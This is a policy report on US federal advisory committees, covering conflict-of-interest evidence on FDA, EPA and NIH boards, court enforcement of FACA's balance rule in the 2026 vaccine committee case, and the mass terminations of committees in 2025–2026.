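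The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in April 2026, would send the committees' advice to Congress as well as to the bureau. It would require eight committees, including one on computing that covers chips and AI, each with equal numbers of security experts, industry specialists and academics. Congress would receive the minutes within 30 days of each meeting and recommendations at least once a year. Legislators could then compare the advice with the bureau's decisions, but the bureau could still change a control without consulting a committee first. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced by June also provides for technical advisory committees, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026).

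## Do members' interests bias the advice?

Financial ties seem to bias some advisers' votes, mainly when a member's only ties are to the company whose product the committee is reviewing. There is much less evidence that such ties have changed a whole committee's recommendation. For dual-use research, a scientist's stake in the field and an official's power to choose the advisers may matter more, but researchers have measured these far less.

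### How a committee can be captured

A research field can capture an advisory body when members depend on the kind of work they are judging. A virologist advising on virus experiments may need such experiments for grants, publications and students' careers. If the agency that funds the experiments also runs the committee, the virologist may hesitate to embarrass the agency. Members' convictions can also bias their advice. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, part of a study of FDA committees, calls this "intellectual bias" and treats it as a separate problem from financial conflict.

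Industry can capture a committee through the same relationships that give its members their expertise. Companies pay leading scientists to run trials, give talks and serve as consultants, and some scientists own company stock. A member might favor a company to protect this income, or because working with its staff has made the company's arguments seem more convincing.

An appointing official can capture a committee by choosing people whose views are already known, dismissing those who disagree, or keeping awkward questions off the agenda. The advice can then be biased even if every member gives an honest opinion.

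To prove capture, researchers would have to show more than a conflict of interest. They would have to show that the interest led members to give different advice from equally expert people without it, and that this changed the committee's recommendation. Equally expert people may be hard to find for comparison because companies may seek out the best experts. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a study of FDA committees, addresses this with a statistical model that estimates each member's skill separately from any bias. If the suspected capture is by an appointing official, the best proof would be internal records showing that officials picked members for their expected votes.

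### Drug company ties and FDA votes

The most detailed evidence on industry ties is a *Milbank Quarterly* study by Pham-Kanter (2014). It covers 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011. Pham-Kanter compared members' declared financial interests with how often they voted for the sponsor, the company seeking approval. The last column of the table converts the results into percentages, on the assumption that a member with no ties has a 60 percent chance of voting for the sponsor.

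| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | p-value | Chance of a pro-sponsor vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

The effect for members with ties to both sides was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who works for several rival companies has less reason to favor one of them. Members who sat on only the sponsor's advisory boards had by far the largest bias, but their seats may not have caused it, since a company may invite scientists who already think well of its drugs. Genevieve Kanter, who previously published as Pham-Kanter, has put the overall effect of a sponsor tie at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

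Other researchers found no clear effect. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers 5,719 votes on 416 drugs from 1997 to 2012. Experts with a conflict of interest voted for approval 64.2 percent of the time and experts without one 62.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute is based at George Mason University, and the board that reviews its work included a lawyer for the drug company Pfizer.

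The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The Searle researchers also looked separately at members with sponsor ties and found no significant difference. But of the conflicts they recorded from 2002 to 2012, 89.1 percent involved a competitor and 24.5 percent involved the sponsor. Because these add up to 113.6 percent, at least 13.6 percent of the conflicts involved both, which is more than half of the sponsor conflicts. Pham-Kanter also found no significant bias among members with both kinds of tie.

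The Searle researchers also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. Excluding members with ties to the sponsor changed no recommendations, while excluding those with any conflict changed five, three toward approval and two toward rejection. This is the best available evidence on whether industry ties changed committees' advice, and it suggests that they rarely did. But a recount cannot correct for other members' votes that conflicted members may have swayed during the discussion.

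Later work has not settled the question. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Cooper and Golec had both worked on the Searle study, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

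The pattern was much stronger among members of the public who testify at the meetings. A quarter of these speakers disclosed a financial conflict, and their odds of giving favorable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. The FDA asks speakers to consider disclosing their financial ties but does not screen speakers in advance. A committee whose own members have no conflicts may therefore still hear testimony tilted in the sponsor's favor.

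### The cost of excluding experts

Opponents of stricter conflict-of-interest rules usually argue that few people understand a specialized technique, and that most of those who do have worked with the companies or agencies involved. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says* reports that an independent review commissioned by the FDA found conflict-free committees would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields. The Searle report cites a survey in which about 60 percent of academic medical researchers said industry involvement had contributed to their most important scientific work.

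In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers that let FDA advisers take part despite a conflict of interest. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that votes for approval increased. If Congress wanted to make committees less favorable to industry, the cap seems to have had the opposite effect. Congress removed it in 2012.

A committee can reduce its members' conflicts of interest and still fill its seats. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) examined two committees from 2000 to 2024. On the one that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8 to 5.0 percent. On the FDA's vaccine committee, it stayed below 4 percent from 2010 on. Most of the remaining conflicts were research support, and from 2016 on, fewer than 1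 percent of members on either committee reported consulting fees, stock or royalties. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who replaced the CDC committee in 2025, had said that 97 percent of its members had conflicts. That figure came from a 2000 congressional report on a single vaccine. The study did not measure whether the members' expertise had declined.

### How the FDA checks for conflicts

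The FDA relies on its advisers to report their own interests. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they do not check other sources because they consider those sources unreliable or not directly relevant (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026).

GAO examined 17 meetings that the FDA's committees on opioids held from June 2018 to May 2025. The FDA had issued 496 invitations to members, and conflicts of interest led to 15 recusals, or about 3 percent. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. In seven cases, it also let members take part despite a relationship that might make them look partial. Recusals were more common on the cancer drug committee, at 57 of 673 invitations, or about 8 percent, and the FDA gave that committee's members 24 waivers.

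These numbers don't show how many conflicts the FDA missed. Outsiders also can't easily tell how the FDA decides which conflicts matter, because it still hasn't finished guidance that a law required more than 13 years ago. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a date for finishing it. GAO did not examine the expert panels that the FDA has convened in place of some committee meetings. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen publication, objects that FDA leaders paid too little attention to the panelists' conflicts.

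### Grant holders at the Environmental Protection Agency

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred current EPA grant holders from the agency's advisory committees. He said this would make advisers independent of the agency. Critics objected that the rule treated public research money as a worse conflict than private pay. At a 2019 hearing, Representative Mikie Sherrill complained that Pruitt had banned some researchers but still let people paid by industry serve (Government Executive, 2019).

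GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) reports that academics on the Science Advisory Board, the EPA's largest committee, fell from 36 of 47 members in January 2017 to 22 of 44 in March 2018. On the Board of Scientific Counselors, they fell from 11 of 17 to 3 of 15. After the previous change of president, in 2009, the academic share of the Science Advisory Board hardly changed.

The EPA also changed how it picked members. Its handbook calls for staff to write down which candidates they recommend and why. In fiscal year 2018, the agency appointed 20 people to the Science Advisory Board and its clean air committee without these documents. Senior officials asked for briefings instead and chose from the full list of nominees. GAO also checked 74 members' financial disclosure forms from across the agency and found 17 that no ethics official had signed to confirm that the member complied with the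 rules.

The EPA replied that academics had dominated the Science Advisory Board, that it had deliberately reduced their share to improve the balance, and that briefings allowed a fuller discussion of candidates. A committee that is 77 percent academic may well lack other useful knowledge. But without the staff's written reasons, nobody outside the agency can check whether officials chose members for their knowledge or for their views. GAO studied who the members were and how the EPA appointed them. It did not study whether the committees' advice changed, so its findings are evidence only of an opportunity for capture.

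In early 2019, federal district courts dismissed two challenges to the EPA's ban on grant holders serving as advisers. But a federal court in New York ruled against the ban in February 2020, and in April an appeals court in Washington revived one of the dismissed cases. Both courts faulted the EPA for not adequately explaining why it had abandoned its earlier policy of letting grant holders serve, but neither held that an agency could never adopt such a ban.

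### NIH as funder and host

The same issue arises in biosecurity, where NIH funds much of the research on which the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises and also staffs the board. When the board began reviewing gain-of-function research in 2014, the scientists Richard Roberts and David Relman saw an apparent conflict of interest in this arrangement, according to CIDRAP's *Experts air concerns about federal gain-of-function review*. They pointed out that NIH would also commission the study of the research's risks and benefits. NIH also administers the rules on members' own conflicts. Jessica Tucker of NIH, the board's designated federal officer, explained those rules at a February 2022 meeting, according to the minutes (NSABB (2022)).

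There is little evidence that NIH's money makes the members compliant. In 2011 they unanimously opposed full publication of two studies that NIH had funded. In draft recommendations in January 2023, the board faulted NIH for referring few projects for extra review, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that campaigns against such research. Just before the board met to finish its work, virologists warned in a statement that more regulation would stifle basic research, according to OPB's *Virologists defend their science as officials eye more oversight of risky experiments* (2023). The board still approved the wider rules, which it probably would not have done if it mainly served the field.

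NIH's control over the board's membership and agenda is a more serious concern. According to Lincoln Daily News, a former member said NIH had narrowed the board's responsibilities and not followed through on requests to study contentious subjects. In July 2014, NIH replaced founding members without warning them. The biologist Richard Ebright said there was "no serious doubt" that the aim was to eliminate review of gain-of-function work on potential pandemic pathogens. His claim goes beyond the evidence, since some turnover was overdue and the new board recommended broader review in 2016. Michael Osterholm's complaint about the 2012 agenda was also about NIH's control of the process.

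Wolinetz, the former NIH official, told senators in 2024 that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world and that officials had developed it with advice from committees such as the NSABB. This is not a reason for NIH to host the board, because the board's staff could work elsewhere and still consult NIH's scientists.

A better reply is that experts are scarce. U.S. Right to Know reports that NIH has paid for nearly all publicly funded research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, so a ban like the EPA's would exclude most of the scientists who do this work. The board needs some of them because an outsider may not know what an experiment is likely to produce, but it needs fewer to judge whether the experiment is worthwhile. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how far such research has directly led to vaccines and treatments. Scientists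 in the field know the most about these benefits but have the most reason to be optimistic about them. Insiders can also err toward caution, as the molecular biologists on the early Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee did.

There is no public proof that NIH captured the biosecurity board. Nobody has compared the advice of members who held NIH grants with that of equally expert members who did not, and the board votes too rarely to allow a study like Pham-Kanter's. Even so, NIH's double role is a weakness that the government could remove without losing any of the board's expertise.

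### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time, less privacy for members | Members keep their interests, and may not report all of them |
| Recusal | The committee loses an expert on the subject that person knows best | Impractical when a policy affects a whole field |
| Ban on grant holders | Loss of active researchers | Does not address industry ties or biased appointments |
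| Lay members | Fewer seats for specialists | Lay members can have conflicts too |
| Independent secretariat | A separate budget and staff | Whoever appoints the members can still choose allies |
| Published dissents | Members may face retaliation | Little use if an official has appointed only people who agree |

Disclosure takes little effort, but it can put people at risk. HHS refused to give GAO the names of the people who reviewed the riskiest pathogen proposals, and the group's chair, Chris Hassell, said that NIH staff had received threats. An agency could withhold reviewers' names and still publish their areas of expertise. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS release this kind of information, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

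Recusal suits a question about one company's product. Pham-Kanter's results support recusing members tied only to the sponsor, since a simple count of ties would treat them the same as members who work for several competing companies. Recusal is much less practical for dual-use policy, because every virologist has a stake in a general rule on virus research, and recusing them all would leave the committee without virologists.

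Some lay members have indirect ties to industry through advocacy groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money. At 11 percent, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Many of these ties were not mentioned at the meetings. The Searle researchers found that patient representatives with conflicts voted for approval 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.2 percent for those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Agencies that appoint lay members should screen the finances of both the members and their organizations.

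An independent secretariat would directly address NIH's double role. The Risky Research Review Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would go further by creating a separate board to decide whether agencies may fund high-risk research. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation support the bill because they think the board would be free of agency bias. The president would nominate the board's members and the Senate would confirm them. This would reduce the funding agency's influence but increase the president's, and a Senate controlled by the president's party might not be much of a check.

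One remedy for bias is to publish dissents, which requires no new institution. The biosecurity board's 2012 findings included the reasons of the six members who opposed publishing Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, so readers could judge the majority's argument against the strongest objections from other board members. Secrecy limits this remedy for advice on weapons and intelligence. The two annexes to the 1949 hydrogen bomb report set out the advisers' disagreement clearly, but the public could not read them for 25 years.

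## Can courts enforce balanced membership?

Courts can enforce FACA's balance rule, but some have refused to, and challengers seldom win. In the largest case so far, a federal judge suspended 13 members of the committee that advises the government on immunization in March 2026, because the committee probably lacked the balance of expertise its work required. By October, the committee had still not met.

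### Whether judges have a standard to apply

FACA does not give anyone a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency actions. That act excludes decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", which judges take to mean decisions for which Congress gave courts no meaningful standard to apply. The balance rule is an obvious candidate for this exclusion because it requires a fair balance of viewpoints but does not list them. On a food safety committee, the relevant viewpoints might be those of microbiologists, meatpackers, grocers, doctors or people who have had food poisoning, and a court could divide each group further.

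In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed about whether courts can enforce balanced membership. Consumer groups complained that the committee had members from the food industry but no consumer advocates. Laurence Silberman thought courts had no principled way to decide which viewpoints counted. Daniel Friedman found the membership balanced enough for technical work. Harry Edwards would have ruled for the consumer groups. The groups therefore lost by two votes to one, although only Silberman thought courts should not decide the question.

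Other appeals courts then took opposite sides. In *Cargill v. United States* (1999), mining companies objected to the board of scientists reviewing a federal study of diesel exhaust and miners' health. The Fifth Circuit held that judges could apply the balance rule, but the companies still lost, because a scientific review did not need mine operators. In 2008, public health groups sought seats on the committees through which industries advise the US Trade Representative. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their case because neither FACA nor the trade law contained a standard judges could use to decide which interests deserved a seat.

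The First Circuit sided with the Fifth Circuit in March 2020. It revived a challenge to the EPA's ban on advisers who held EPA grants, holding that courts could review whether a committee's membership was fairly balanced for its functions.

Later that year, challengers won outright against a presidential commission on law enforcement whose members all came from law enforcement. Federal district judge John Bates in Washington reasoned that Congress had passed FACA "to constrain executive discretion" and so probably wanted courts to review compliance. The commission had also met without a charter or proper public notice. Bates first stopped its work, then let the Justice Department publish its report with a notice of the violation.

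In the 1989 and 1999 cases, the challengers wanted one more viewpoint on a technical committee that otherwise worked normally, and most of the judges who reached the question thought the existing members were enough. The 2020 commission was much easier to rule against because it had only one kind of member and had ignored most of FACA's other rules.

### The new vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised on vaccine use since 1964. Several laws give its recommendations practical force. For example, insurers must cover a vaccine at no cost to the patient once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendation.

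Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on June 9, 2025, and announced the first replacements two days later. He appointed more in September and January. The new committee voted against a mercury-based preservative in flu vaccines. It also replaced routine COVID-19 vaccination with individual decisions between patients and doctors, and made a similar change to hepatitis B vaccination for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus.

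The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued over an earlier COVID-19 directive. In November 2025 they added a challenge to the committee's membership, but not to the dismissals. Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts issued a preliminary ruling on March 16, 2026, in Murphy (2026), *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. He decided only that the groups were likely to win and that some of the government's actions should stop while the case continued.

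### How the judge measured balance

Murphy largely avoided the difficulty that had troubled Silberman in 1989 by working from the committee's job and the department's own documents instead of drawing up his own list of viewpoints. The committee's job is to recommend how Americans should use vaccines, and Murphy consulted the documents to see what knowledge that required. The charter called for experts in immunization practice, the clinical use of vaccines, vaccine research, or the assessment of vaccine safety and effectiveness. A separate membership balance plan set out similar requirements and a procedure for finding candidates.

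By then the committee had 15 members. Murphy found that six appeared to have no relevant vaccine expertise, among them a cardiologist, an emergency physician and a psychiatrist. Another three had some related experience but, in his view, not enough. One of these three, a professor of operations management, had only two papers on vaccines in the court record, both from 2025. That left six members with meaningful experience "even under the most generous reading", and Murphy had assumed it for two of them, who were appointed in late February.

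Murphy also considered how Kennedy had chosen the new members. Recruitment had historically taken about two years and included a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and review by a steering committee. Kennedy named the first new members less than four months after taking office, and the department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register. The department gave no reason for abandoning its usual procedure, and Murphy treated this both as evidence of imbalance and as a separate legal fault.

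The medical groups also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. Murphy did not rule on whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, and he based his finding about its balance on expertise and procedure. But he did connect expertise to opinion, reasoning that people outside a field cannot represent the range of views within it.

Some of Murphy's judgments about individual members are open to dispute. One of the three he found to have too little expertise was an epidemiologist with more than two decades of research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases, and the charter also mentions public health. The government did little to defend its appointees. Rick Jaffe, a lawyer for Children's Health Defense, a group that supports Kennedy's changes, complains that the government only referred the court to the committee's web page (Jaffe (2026),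 *Dispatch from the Trenches of AAP v. Kennedy*). Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more expertise. The ruling is therefore stronger evidence that officials must be able to explain their choices than that these nine people were unfit to serve.

### What the order stopped

Murphy issued a stay, which suspends an action while a case continues. The table shows how he treated each action.

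| Action | Ruling of March 16, 2026 | Did the government appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine directive of May 2025 | Left alone, since later actions may have replaced it | Not applicable |
| 13 appointments from June 2025 to January 2026 | Stayed | Yes |
| Two appointments of February 27, 2026 | Left alone, since they came after the request for relief | Not applicable |
| All votes by the challenged committee | Stayed | No |
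| Childhood vaccine schedule of January 2026 | Stayed | No |

The last item raised the different question of whether officials could act without consulting the committee. On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director had cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. He relied on advice from the heads of three other health agencies and on practice in countries such as Denmark and Japan.

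The government argued that the health secretary's general power to advise states allowed this and that courts could not review it. Murphy asked whether courts could review a policy that encouraged people to catch measles, and the government's lawyer said no. Murphy disagreed. He held that the CDC must at least consider the committee's recommendations before changing the schedule, because Congress had mentioned the committee in so many laws on vaccine coverage. He did not decide whether the director could then reject them.

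His second ground was that the CDC had stopped consulting the committee, a decades-old practice, without explaining why. In *We’ve asked the First Circuit to unfreeze federal vaccine policy* (2026), Jaffe warns that any agency that consults its advisers voluntarily could now be bound to continue. This overstates the risk, because the main ground depended on laws that name this committee, and an agency could answer the second by giving a good reason for the change. But a cautious official might still prefer not to start consulting advisers regularly.

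### The government's appeal

The government did not ask the First Circuit to hold that the balance rule is unenforceable. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, accept that courts can enforce it in two ways. A court can review a general directive about who may serve, such as the EPA's ban, or it can review a final decision that relied on an unbalanced committee. They deny that it can review the appointment of individual members. Their main arguments are:

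- An appointment is a personnel choice, which the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover. Otherwise, anyone interested in the work of roughly a thousand federal committees could sue over their members.
- The medical groups' injuries came from changes in vaccine policy, and Murphy had already stayed those changes separately.
- Courts should check an agency's stated reasons. Murphy had instead graded résumés, and had treated missing evidence about a member's expertise as evidence against the government.
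- Nobody had asked for a stay of the appointments, and no court had ever used one to correct an imbalance. It even removed members whom Murphy had not found unqualified.

The medical groups replied that the first argument would let an official evade the rule by making one-sided appointments without writing down a policy. This seems right in practice. The government's alternative, waiting for a decision and challenging that, works reasonably well for vaccine recommendations because they have legal consequences, but it would work badly for a committee whose advice an agency can follow without saying so.

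The government has a stronger argument about the remedy. It had proposed that, if Murphy found an imbalance, he stay only as many appointments as necessary and let Kennedy fill the four empty seats. Murphy refused because he thought picking out individuals would intrude more on the secretary's choice than suspending the whole group. His stay left two people on the 19-seat committee. He declined to forbid the committee to meet, though he recognized that it could not meet with so few members.

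A three-judge panel heard the appeal on October 6. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorized or justified blocking the appointees. He also struggled to identify the harm the stay was meant to prevent. The court had apparently not ruled by early November. If it accepts the government's narrower argument about the remedy, the balance rule would remain enforceable in the First Circuit, but judges there would have less power to remove members.

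### A climate panel outside FACA

In another Massachusetts case, officials had not treated their advisers as a FACA committee. In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers known for questioning mainstream climate science and had them write a report in private as the Climate Working Group. The EPA cited the report when proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Two environmental groups sued, and the Energy Department disbanded the group that September.

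The case continued after the panel was closed, and on January 30, 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the department had violated FACA. By then the report had been public for six months, and declaring that officials had produced it unlawfully could not undo any influence it already had. The EPA completed the repeal in February, saying that it did not rely on the report. The lawsuit may have helped deny the panel's work official standing, but it did not change the EPA's decision.

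### What enforcement achieves

The court's order in the vaccine lawsuit immediately restored the earlier childhood schedule and suspended the new committee's votes. Few of the advisory committees that agencies have ignored or overruled influenced policy so directly. But the order came nine months after Kennedy dismissed the old members, and by then the new members had changed recommendations that doctors and insurers use.

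Between the ruling and the appeal hearing, the committee canceled two meetings, and Raymond reported that a third, due in late October, would probably be canceled too. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) gives an example of the disruption, a newly approved flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said that the government had also not decided whether to recommend an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). IDSA Reporter belongs to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups that sued. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid".

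Each side blames the other for the delay. The government told the appeals court that it needed a ruling before flu season, and one of the groups' lawyers had said in an interview that they would challenge further appointments. *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* (Berg, 2026) reports that the groups said the department had itself stalled for months. The filings listed in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al* give the groups some support, since the government waited 44 days to appeal and another 44 to ask the court to hurry. Kennedy could also have tried appointing people with obvious vaccine expertise, whom the groups would have found hard to oppose.

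There is some sign of deterrence, as the department is now accepting public nominations until December 31, 2026, which is closer to the procedure it skipped in 2025. But officials have also changed the standards that Murphy used. In December 2025, before his ruling, the General Services Administration stopped requiring agencies to write membership balance plans. In June 2026, Kennedy's department gave the committee a new charter that plays down vaccine recommendations. *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that the charter also widens the criteria for membership. A committee with a vaguer job needs less specific expertise, so the same 13 people might look better balanced under the new charter.

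A dual-use committee would gain less from a similar lawsuit. Kennedy has a reason to repair the vaccine committee, because under Murphy's ruling the CDC cannot change the schedule without it. No decision has to wait for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has seldom met, so suspending its members would hardly hinder officials. A judge also could not stay its reports, because they have no legal effect. A court could instead bar an agency from using a committee's work, as one in Montana did in 2019, but the agency could often reach the same decision on other grounds.

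### Balance of opinion and balance of expertise

A committee has balance of opinion if its members hold the main competing views on the question. It has balance of expertise if they know the subjects needed to answer it. FACA's wording covers both, since it mentions points of view and the functions to be performed. The law enforcement commission had plenty of expertise but represented only one side of the subject, while Murphy faulted the vaccine committee for gaps in its members' knowledge.

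The two kinds of balance differ when most informed people agree. Mirror bacteria, the mirror-image microbes covered by the July 2026 funding ban, are a good test case. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and urged that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had previously worked toward making mirror cells. Individual mirror molecules raise less concern because they cannot reproduce, and they could be used to make longer-lasting drugs.

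Suppose 95 percent of scientists who have studied the question oppose making the bacteria. A ten-member committee with five on each side would give the minority ten times its share of informed opinion, and the public might conclude that experts were evenly divided. Choosing ten of these scientists at random would avoid that overrepresentation, but about 60 percent of the time the committee would have no one from the minority. A judge who required balance of opinion would have to choose between these methods, and FACA offers no guidance on which to use.

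Balancing expertise is more useful than balancing opinions. A committee on mirror bacteria would need people who understand immunity, ecology, synthetic biology and drug chemistry. They would probably all oppose making the bacteria, but their agreement would not be evidence of bias. Ten immunologists might also oppose it, but they would be much worse at deciding which work on mirror molecules could safely continue. A court can also check expertise more easily than opinions, by comparing members' training and experience with the committee's charter.

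Requiring members to be experts does not ensure balance when fields disagree. A committee made up mainly of virologists would probably view gain-of-function research more favorably than one made up mainly of biosecurity specialists, and both could claim to be expert. Whoever decides which fields are relevant therefore strongly influences the advice. The climate panel raises a related problem, because its members had relevant credentials but Wright had picked them from a small minority of experts.

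A lopsided committee is acceptable if it reflects what informed people think, but not if an official chose its members for the answer they would give. FACA's separate ban on inappropriate influence by the appointing official fits the second case better than a count of opinions would. The best evidence would be the official's own selection records, but Woodward and Zorn argue that lawsuits over appointments should not let courts demand them.

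## Does a statute protect a committee, and can its advice be made binding?

An act of Congress usually stops officials from abolishing a committee, but they can still dismiss its members or stop asking for its advice, and in 2025 and 2026 they did both. Congress could make a committee harder to ignore by making its decisions binding. Its members would then be officers under the US Constitution, and the rules for appointing and supervising officers would limit the committee's independence.

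### Counting the terminations

President Trump's order of February 19, 2025, closed several advisory committees and told officials to look for others that were unnecessary. By Nature's count, republished in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended 77 committees that year, more than a quarter of its total. HHS had ended two in fiscal year 2024.

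Other counts are higher because they cover more of the government or a different period. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports about 160 terminations across all agencies in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, compared with a yearly average of 39 since 1997. Six of those terminations happened under President Biden. Nature counted more than 100 closures at science agencies, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*. They may define a science agency differently. Mergers also complicate the totals, since the Energy Department replaced six specialist committees with one.

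The totals also mix committees that did very different work. Among the boards NIH closed, more than two dozen reviewed grant applications and similar matters, and much of that work went to temporary panels outside FACA. A former chairman of one board thinks the quality of review has suffered, but closing these boards took away little policy advice. On the other hand, the totals omit committees that still exist on paper but have no members. The Department of Homeland Security had about a dozen of these by autumn 2025.

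HHS held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, 64 percent fewer than its average of 255 over the previous ten years. The 43-day government shutdown that autumn can explain only a small part of the drop. NASA closed 6 of its 11 committees and held 10 meetings, compared with an average of 35.

### Reasons for and against the closures

The stated aims of Trump's order were to reduce waste, abuse and inflation and to promote freedom and innovation. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Nature that a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. NASA's head of science, Nicola Fox, said the agency still gets advice from other sources, including the National Academies. Carrie Wolinetz, the former NIH official, criticizes the scale of the closures but agrees that some committees outlive their purpose and that agencies should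 check for this regularly.

In almost a third of the terminations Bloomberg Law counted, the agency had recommended keeping the committee, which weakens the administration's case. The Transportation Department, for example, wanted to keep a board on the dangers of lithium ion batteries in aircraft. The savings were also small in at least some cases. An Agriculture Department committee on fruit and vegetables spent $81,000 in its last full fiscal year, mostly on travel, and one member said the committee would have been willing to meet online.

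Critics say the government has lost expertise and a public place to discuss its decisions. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on two of the closed committees, recalls that a committee he belonged to advised the Energy Department against an investment in supercomputers, and that the department's leaders reluctantly agreed. If his account is accurate, the advice passes the adoption test, because officials followed it even though they had wanted something else.

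After the Commerce Department closed the Census Bureau's scientific committee in March 2025, its members formed an independent version and published their own recommendations. The bureau has no duty to respond to these recommendations, but FACA didn't require it to respond to the official committee's advice either.

### Which committees the law saved

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of basic research, offers the clearest comparison. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Agencies Closing Science Advisory Committees* that on April 15, 2025, the NSF announced the closure of 12 advisory committees and kept five that a statute required. It closed its committee on mathematical and physical sciences but kept the one on astronomy and astrophysics, which was among the required five. Nature counted 14 closures at the NSF that year.

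Congress had created more than 580 committees across the government. If none of these was among the 160 terminated committees that Bloomberg Law counted, then in one year officials ended roughly a third of the committees Congress had not created. The legal requirement therefore seems to have protected many committees from abolition. The table separates this protection from three others that a committee needs to work.

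| Protection | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A law requiring the committee | NSF kept five required committees in 2025 |
| Membership | Limits on dismissal and a duty to fill empty seats | Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board in 2026 |
| Budget | Money from Congress each year | Congress ended funding for its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 |
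| Use | A rule that officials must seek the advice before deciding | NIH did not convene a required board during its 2025 reorganization |

### The National Science Board

Congress created the National Science Board and the National Science Foundation in the same 1950 law. The board has 24 part-time members, whom the president appoints to staggered six-year terms, and the foundation's director normally sits with them. Besides advising, the board helps set the foundation's policies, and its formal duties include approving programs and awards, according to Michigan Public (2026).

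On April 24, 2026, all 22 serving board members received an email ending their positions immediately. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* notes that only Congress can dissolve the board. The board was due to meet on May 5, but the meeting did not take place. Members said the board had been about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China.

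Staggered terms are meant to prevent a complete turnover, but a fixed term does not by itself protect a member from dismissal. Courts presume that whoever appoints an official may also remove them unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In early 2025 the administration dismissed the members of two statutory committees at the Environmental Protection Agency, the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. That June, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the members of the vaccine committee.

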